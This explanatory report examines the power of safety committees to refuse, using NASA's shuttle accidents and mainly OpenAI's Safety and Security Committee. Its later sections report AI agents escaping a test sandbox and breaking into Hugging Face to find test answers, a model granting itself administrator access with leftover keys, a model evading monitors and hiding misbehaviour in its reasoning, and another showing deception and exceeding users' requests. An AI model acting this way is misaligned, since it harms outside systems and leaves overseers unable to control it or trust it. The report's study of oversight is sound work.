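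### Challenger and Columbia

The clearest example of a reversed refusal came on the evening of 27 January 1986, during a conference call about launching the space shuttle Challenger the next day. Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, which had rubber O-rings in their joints to contain hot gas. Its engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rings, and the company advised against launching. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and forecasters expected the temperature to fall well below freezing that night.

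According to the presidential commission on the accident (1986), chaired by William Rogers, NASA officials attacked the engineers' reasoning, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer in private. One of its senior managers told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, although the engineers hadn't changed their minds. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

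NASA hadn't formally overridden anyone. One of its managers had said on the call that he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but wouldn't launch against it. This gave Thiokol something close to a veto, so those who wanted to launch had to get the company to withdraw its advice. NASA was one of Thiokol's most important customers, and nothing stopped Thiokol's managers from overruling their own engineers. The officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the argument.

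The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought this account put too much weight on one night. As the Governor's Independent Investigation Panel summarised her work, engineers had known of a design flaw in the joint since 1977, and the rings had been damaged on earlier flights that ended safely. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*. By the time the engineers objected to the cold, their managers had been accepting damaged rings for years. NASA had also placed a formal restriction on launches in 1985 because of the joint, then waived it for every flight that followed.

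The Rogers commission found that nobody had thought to include NASA's safety staff in the call. NASA responded by creating a headquarters safety office whose head reported to the agency's administrator. But the shuttle's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but mission managers didn't pursue the requests and cancelled one already under way. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety staff had attended the important meetings but said little. Without photographs, the engineers couldn't prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The board noted that this burden fell on them, when the managers should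 have had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would independently check that each shuttle was ready to launch. A manager under pressure to meet a launch date could no longer waive a restriction alone, as one did before the Challenger accident.

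NASA set up the first version of its technical authority system in 2005 and redesigned it the following year. It now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. Their representatives work alongside each project but report through a separate chain of command. If a project manager and a technical authority disagree, the dispute moves up one level at a time, as far as the administrator, who can settle it. A higher official can therefore override a technical authority's refusal, but there is a record of who did so.

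In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared themselves "no-go" because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the shuttle, since the crew could wait at the International Space Station if foam seriously damaged it, and that a delay would crowd later flights into too little time. The two officials recorded their objections but didn't fight the decision further, because they agreed that the crew could shelter at the station. The shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely.

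Like the reversal at Thiokol, this override was made under schedule pressure, but it differed in almost every other respect. The person who made the decision heard the objection directly, gave his reasons in public and answered a specific worry about the crew. The safe landing doesn't prove him right, just as earlier safe landings didn't prove that damaged O-rings were harmless.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the new system worked. At its earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more flights safely without changing anything.

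By contrast, NASA decided in 2024 not to bring two astronauts home in Boeing's new Starliner capsule, although Boeing maintained that the capsule could return them safely. NASA had allowed it to carry them to the space station, but it leaked helium and lost several thrusters on the way. NASA's technical authorities and programme managers reviewed the evidence for weeks, and in August every group that NASA polled favoured sending the capsule back empty. It landed without serious trouble, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. NASA's own investigation, published in 2026, still criticised the agency's leadership and decision-making on the mission.

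### Which failure was most common

Sorting the accidents requires some judgement, because most of them involved more than one failure.

| Accident | Safety body | Main failure | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Big Branch | Board committee | It knew of the violations and didn't act | It didn't get the safety reports it was due; managers punished a foreman who stopped work |
| Texas City | Board committee | Nobody gave it a true picture of the danger | It didn't look beyond injury rates |
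| Deepwater Horizon | Board committee; stop-work authority on the rig | Those with power to stop the work didn't know of the danger | BP had weak checks on engineering decisions |
| 737 MAX crashes | Management bodies, with no board committee for aircraft safety | Nobody told the directors | The directors did little after the first crash |
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers; NASA's launch reviews | Managers reversed a refusal | The officials who approved the launch didn't know of the dispute |
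| Columbia | NASA's safety staff | Managers didn't seek the evidence needed for a refusal | The safety staff didn't insist |

By this count, one accident followed the reversal of a refusal. In four others, the facts didn't reach the right people, so nobody refused, and in the sixth, a committee failed to act. A reader could fairly count Columbia and the second 737 MAX crash as failures to act instead. Challenger would still be the only case of a reversed refusal, and managers reversed it, not a board of directors. None of these inquiries describes directors formally lifting a safety committee's refusal shortly before a disaster.

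Few of these bodies had a formal power to refuse, so their boards had nothing to override, and these cases don't show that the power to override is unimportant. A manager who overrides or punishes enough refusals from junior staff will also eventually receive none, and an inquiry may then record that nobody objected. Collins lost three days' work for stopping production at Upper Big Branch, which could have discouraged other foremen from doing the same. A miner told the panel that investigated the explosion that some colleagues kept quiet because they were "job-scared".

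The cases suggest that the power to issue a binding refusal needs other protections to be useful. It would not have helped BP's directors, who thought their refineries were safe. At Massey, it would have helped only if the committee's members had been willing to use it against Blankenship. It would have been most useful to Thiokol's engineers, provided that their managers couldn't exercise it for them.

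### Overrides and stops that don't lead to inquiries

These accidents are seriously limited as evidence because overrides usually get investigated only when they end in disaster. Suppose managers at many companies override 200 refusals, and two of those decisions lead to major accidents. Investigators will write at length about those two, and hardly anyone will hear about the other 198, some of which were sensible. Griffin's decision in 2006 is on record mainly because the shuttle was getting national attention. Refusals that prevent accidents also tend to go unrecorded, because there is no accident to investigate.

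The share of disasters that followed an override can't show how dangerous overrides are. Measuring that danger also requires knowing how often managers override refusals and nothing goes wrong, and how often disasters follow when managers accept refusals. Inquiries are much better at showing how a particular safety body lost its influence.

In 2006 Pfizer stopped a drug trial on the advice of a committee that had no power to enforce it. The company was testing torcetrapib, a drug meant to raise "good" cholesterol, on about 15,000 patients, and had spent roughly $800 million on it. Two days after Pfizer's chief executive praised the drug to investors as one of the most important of its generation, the independent committee monitoring the trial advised the company to stop. Among patients taking torcetrapib, 82 had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer ended the trial at once and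 abandoned the drug, and its shares fell by about a tenth when the market opened.

Pfizer had little to gain by rejecting the committee's advice, because the FDA was very unlikely to approve the drug with those results. The committee had counted deaths in two randomly assigned groups, so the company couldn't easily dismiss the result as one expert's opinion. The members also saw the figures without waiting for managers to pass them on. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had only one evening to persuade their managers, and their evidence was a few damaged O-rings and an argument about temperature.

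## How the powers have been used at AI companies

AI companies have a much shorter record than NASA or the drug industry. Most of what outsiders know concerns OpenAI, where a lawsuit, a serious security incident and the dismissal of three researchers have made internal decisions public.

### A joint safety board before 2024

Before OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. The joint board was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. When the New York Times asked about the tests in 2024, Microsoft first denied that they had involved any OpenAI model, then checked and confirmed that they had.

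OpenAI's directors learned of the tests by chance. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee told one of them as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned the tests.

Hagey also describes a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

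The dispute came up again in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Piedmont Exedra reported that his lawyer claimed Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. When the lawyer asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, about this claim, Schizer said that if it was true, no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

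"I was not trying to deceive the Board," Altman testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and he blamed the conflict on misunderstandings. The court never decided who was right about the reviews. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims.

Nobody overruled the joint board in either case. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without asking for the board's approval, and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether approval was required. Someone who decides which models need review can exempt a model the board might refuse, which makes overruling the board unnecessary. OpenAI's current rules leave a similar gap, because it's still unclear which decisions need the SSC's approval.

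### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Tasha McCauley, one of the four, testified by video at the Musk trial that Altman had resisted oversight and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors didn't have "the same kind of safety experience".

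OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but they weren't trying to stop a particular model. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the company's March 2024 summary of the findings attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

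Nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but the board couldn't run the company without the staff, who had a large financial stake in its success and had heard almost no explanation for the dismissal. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority without real authority. A safety committee that halts one model asks much less of employees than a board that removes a popular leader, and it can give technical reasons that employees are able to check. But its members may remember 2023 and ask only for stops they expect the staff to accept.

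### Refusals at other companies

Google closed its 2019 outside ethics council before the council's first meeting. Axon announced a plan for taser drones in schools in 2022, shortly after its ethics panel had voted privately, eight to four, against a much more limited trial of the drones by police. Axon paused the project after the panel objected in public, but nine members resigned anyway.

Committees of executives and other senior staff have blocked or restricted AI products at larger companies. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help it decide whom to lend to, after weeks of internal discussion. Google had also blocked features for analysing people's emotions, and Microsoft had restricted software that imitates voices. These decisions show that a company will accept a refusal from its own employees, at least when it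 loses only one customer or feature, which is worth far less than a flagship model.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards than its earlier models had needed. Under the release policy then in force, this decision belonged to management.

### Two delays at OpenAI

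Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's SSC, said in a November 2025 interview that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

Kolter testified at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026, and Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. He said OpenAI's safety committee had "formally requested a delay" twice. Many other times, he said, it had held up a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back and that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

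This is the best public evidence that the SSC's power is real. It has most of what Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask of a company, including a stopping power that someone has used. The delays that followed questions may matter more than the two formal requests, because staff who know that the committee will ask for missing data have a reason to collect it in advance.

Kolter's testimony gives too little detail to judge how strong the power is. He didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted, so they could have been anything from three days waiting for a test report to three months waiting for a new safeguard. He also spoke of requesting delays, although OpenAI's agreement with California lets the committee require them. Management's willingness to grant a request doesn't show what would happen if the committee ordered a delay that management opposed.

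Two requests are also too few to establish a pattern. Even if OpenAI's leaders resisted half of all such requests, there would be a one in four chance that they resisted neither of the first two.

Overlapping membership may also explain the lack of pushback. When the SSC asked OpenAI's for-profit company for a delay, three of the committee's four members also sat on the company's board. They may have persuaded their fellow directors informally, which would be an advantage of having members on both boards. They may also have avoided asking for anything those directors would refuse.

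The public learned of the delays only because a competitor sued OpenAI and a lawyer asked a question that revealed them. OpenAI could publish the number of delays each year, their length and the general reasons for them without disclosing the details of its models.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". The important question for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is when anyone told it about the earlier signs of trouble.

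| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | What is public about the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not known whether anyone told it |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test, but advised that they didn't need to stop it | Not known |
| 4–8 July | The agents crashed an internal server; staff repaired it and resumed testing | Not known |
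| 19–21 July | OpenAI discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and announced it | OpenAI was briefing it regularly on new security controls |
| 24 July | A review of the incident was under way | OpenAI said that the committee was overseeing the review |
| 28 July | The review continued | OpenAI promised to go through the results with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its findings | OpenAI's summary of them doesn't mention the committee |

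The July dates come partly from OpenAI (2026), which updated its first announcement as the investigation went on, and partly from Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Not For Private Gain, which also studied the longer technical report, wrote in September that it still didn't know whether the SSC had any part in the decisions before the attack or had heard about the earlier escapes.

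The committee probably knew little, because managers much closer to the tests weren't fully informed either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the crashed server in early July didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. The company accepted that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

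This resembles the accidents in which nobody refused because the facts didn't reach the right people. The model that did most of the damage was also a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was of no use. Its wider right to approve safety and security decisions might have covered the test, but only if somebody had thought the test worth bringing to the committee.

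A part-time committee can't approve every experiment, but it could require staff to tell it within a day about certain events, such as a model reaching the internet without permission. Staff would also have to keep the test stopped until somebody outside the team approved a restart. Such a rule would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August. These pauses were expensive, and they suggest that management will accept a large delay once the danger is obvious. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, criticised OpenAI's earlier decisions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, in a letter to Altman, he called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once researchers knew the agents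 had gone rogue. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its report.

### Astra's release and the cancelled model

On 1 September, less than two months after the attack, OpenAI rated Astra, a model with even greater hacking ability, as Critical. This rating means that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

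Test results supported that conclusion. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and added tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break in during 56 per cent of the tests when run without its normal safeguards, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent.

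OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier model because it was less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI said Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, during a separate test, another internal model from the same family had used security keys left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator access.

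A careful committee could have either approved Astra on this evidence or asked for more time. Neither announcement names the people who approved the release. OpenAI's framework left the decision to management and still didn't specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level. Anyone who thought Astra's safeguards were inadequate therefore had no written standard to cite, and supporters of the release could argue that whatever safeguards the company had built were enough.

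OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version. On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

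Jain gave the reasons for the decision, but they don't establish who made it. The SSC might have halted the model, management might have accepted the SAG's advice, or researchers might have dropped the model before either body had to vote. If the SSC forced the decision on reluctant executives, this would be the strongest example yet of a binding refusal at an AI company. If the executives made it themselves, it shows that they were cautious in September 2026, and they would be free to decide differently about the next model. OpenAI could settle the question by stating publicly who decided.

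### Part-time members with no known staff

Critics of the SSC mainly object that its members work part-time, that they have no known staff of their own, and that most of them also help run the company they oversee.

Directors normally work part-time, which might be enough for a committee that only approves a few major releases a year. But OpenAI now also makes important safety decisions during training and internal testing. In the summer of 2026, the committee had to oversee an investigation into an unprecedented attack while the company was preparing to release its most dangerous model.

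The lack of staff is probably the more serious problem. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the for-profit company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is a fair account of who does the research, but it leaves out the committee that is responsible for checking it.

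The committee can draw on the company's own specialists, and Kolter testified that about 200 people there worked on safety. But management hires, promotes, dismisses and organises them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other groups. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each kind of risk all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that nobody disputed the new division of responsibility. On either account, management could reorganise the committee's main source of information without the committee's consent. Even five or six staff hired by the committee itself could at least check the information it received and look into anything missing.

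Critics also worry that, because the two boards overlap, directors who spend most of their time on the company's plans may come to see a delay mainly as a problem for those plans. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the nonprofit's ten directors in early September also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Only one of them, Adam D'Angelo, was on the SSC. He runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major customer of OpenAI. By this measure the committee was more independent than the board above it, which is a reason to worry about the board's power to overrule it.

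Paul Christiano's appointment in September answered part of the criticism by filling the second seat that the agreements with California and Delaware reserve for someone outside the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He didn't think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

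OpenAI chose an outspoken expert, although critics of vetoes expect companies to give such posts to agreeable people. The agreements with the two states may have helped, since they forced the board to find somebody new. Still, one expert can't outvote the rest of the committee or read every test result. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members and the company's leaders took the risks, but he advised outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

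OpenAI has promised the states an annual public report on progress towards its mission, which would be one source of such evidence. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's compliance in early September. The group asked that the report cover when the SSC had used its powers, what staff and money the committee had, and how the company had informed it of security incidents.

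### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had recently posted publicly about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and another advisory body, arguing that the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

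In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version of what had happened. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He believed he had followed the rules then in place, though the company was still writing them during the investigation. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor. He said he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, which she had been given access to for recruiting, and said she had reported it within minutes.

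OpenAI rejected this account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that the company said of the fired researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

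The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that builds dangerous technology needs to protect its secrets, and an employee's good intentions don't excuse a serious breach. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel matter. But a rule is hard to follow if the company writes it while the work is going on, and the researchers say that one of the rumoured allegations was never put to them by OpenAI.

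For the SSC, the effect on other employees matters as much as the dispute itself. The committee has no known staff, so it depends on people like these to tell it about problems, directly or through outside experts. If employees conclude that they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, the committee will hear about fewer problems, even if OpenAI was fully justified in all three cases. California's new whistleblower protections may not help, because they don't clearly cover conversations with a private organisation such as METR.

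The committee could reduce this danger by reviewing the evidence behind the dismissals and announcing whether it agreed with them. It could also ask management to notify it before dismissing anyone who works on safety. Facebook's privacy committee already has a stronger version of this right over the company's compliance officers.

### Whether a company should decide at all

Some critics think better committees would not solve the problem. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for cancelling the model but argued that no private company should make such a decision. A company loses customers whenever it holds back its best model, and when the news came out, some of OpenAI's users promised to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps making careful decisions, a competitor that is behind has more to gain from taking a risk. Jackson wanted governments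 to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

After the Hugging Face attack, Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) asked Congress to consider legal safeguards and independent oversight for the development and testing of advanced AI, not only for its release. In September, Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

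Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the most detailed plan from the head of an AI company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

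David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already employs many of the specialists such laws would require, and a smaller competitor would find the same rules more expensive. Lawmakers could solve much of this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build. Anthropic might benefit from its proposals, which is a good reason to read them carefully, but this doesn't show that companies should be free to release whatever they like.

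A stronger objection is that governments make mistakes too. Officials may know less about a model than the company's staff, and they can become overcautious for the same reasons as a safety committee. A government could also use the power to punish a company it disliked. These are reasons to require published criteria and a right of appeal, but an outside authority still has the basic advantage that the company's directors can't vote to overrule it.

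An outside authority would still need a committee like the SSC. A regulator that reviews models shortly before release can't watch every training run, and it would not have seen the model behind the Hugging Face attack. But executives would have more reason to accept the committee's advice if ignoring it was likely to lead to a formal government rejection a few weeks later.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

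No government has that power over OpenAI's releases in the United States, but companies have begun to let outside experts work on their premises. On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published its terms for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the terms give the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

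The first agreements followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, that would examine matters such as model behaviour and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. Each assessor agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes its own conclusions, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

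NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the access was much narrower than an employee's, but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears to go further. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but has no right to veto them.

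In the case of the Hugging Face attack, an assessor who examined only agreed questions would probably not have found the message board in May, since nobody knew to ask about it. An assessor who could read internal discussions and talk freely to staff would have had a better chance.

Assessors can't block a release at either company, but they can make it harder for management to hide a danger from the directors and more embarrassing for directors to ignore one. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, did something like this in August, when they published their own investigation of the Hugging Face attack on the same day as OpenAI's, so outsiders could compare the two.

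OpenAI could make the assessors more useful by having them work for the SSC instead of management, as an auditor works for an audit committee. The SSC would gain experts without building a large staff, and the assessors would report to people who can halt a release. If the board overruled the committee after such a report, the assessors would know and could use their right to publish to tell the public.
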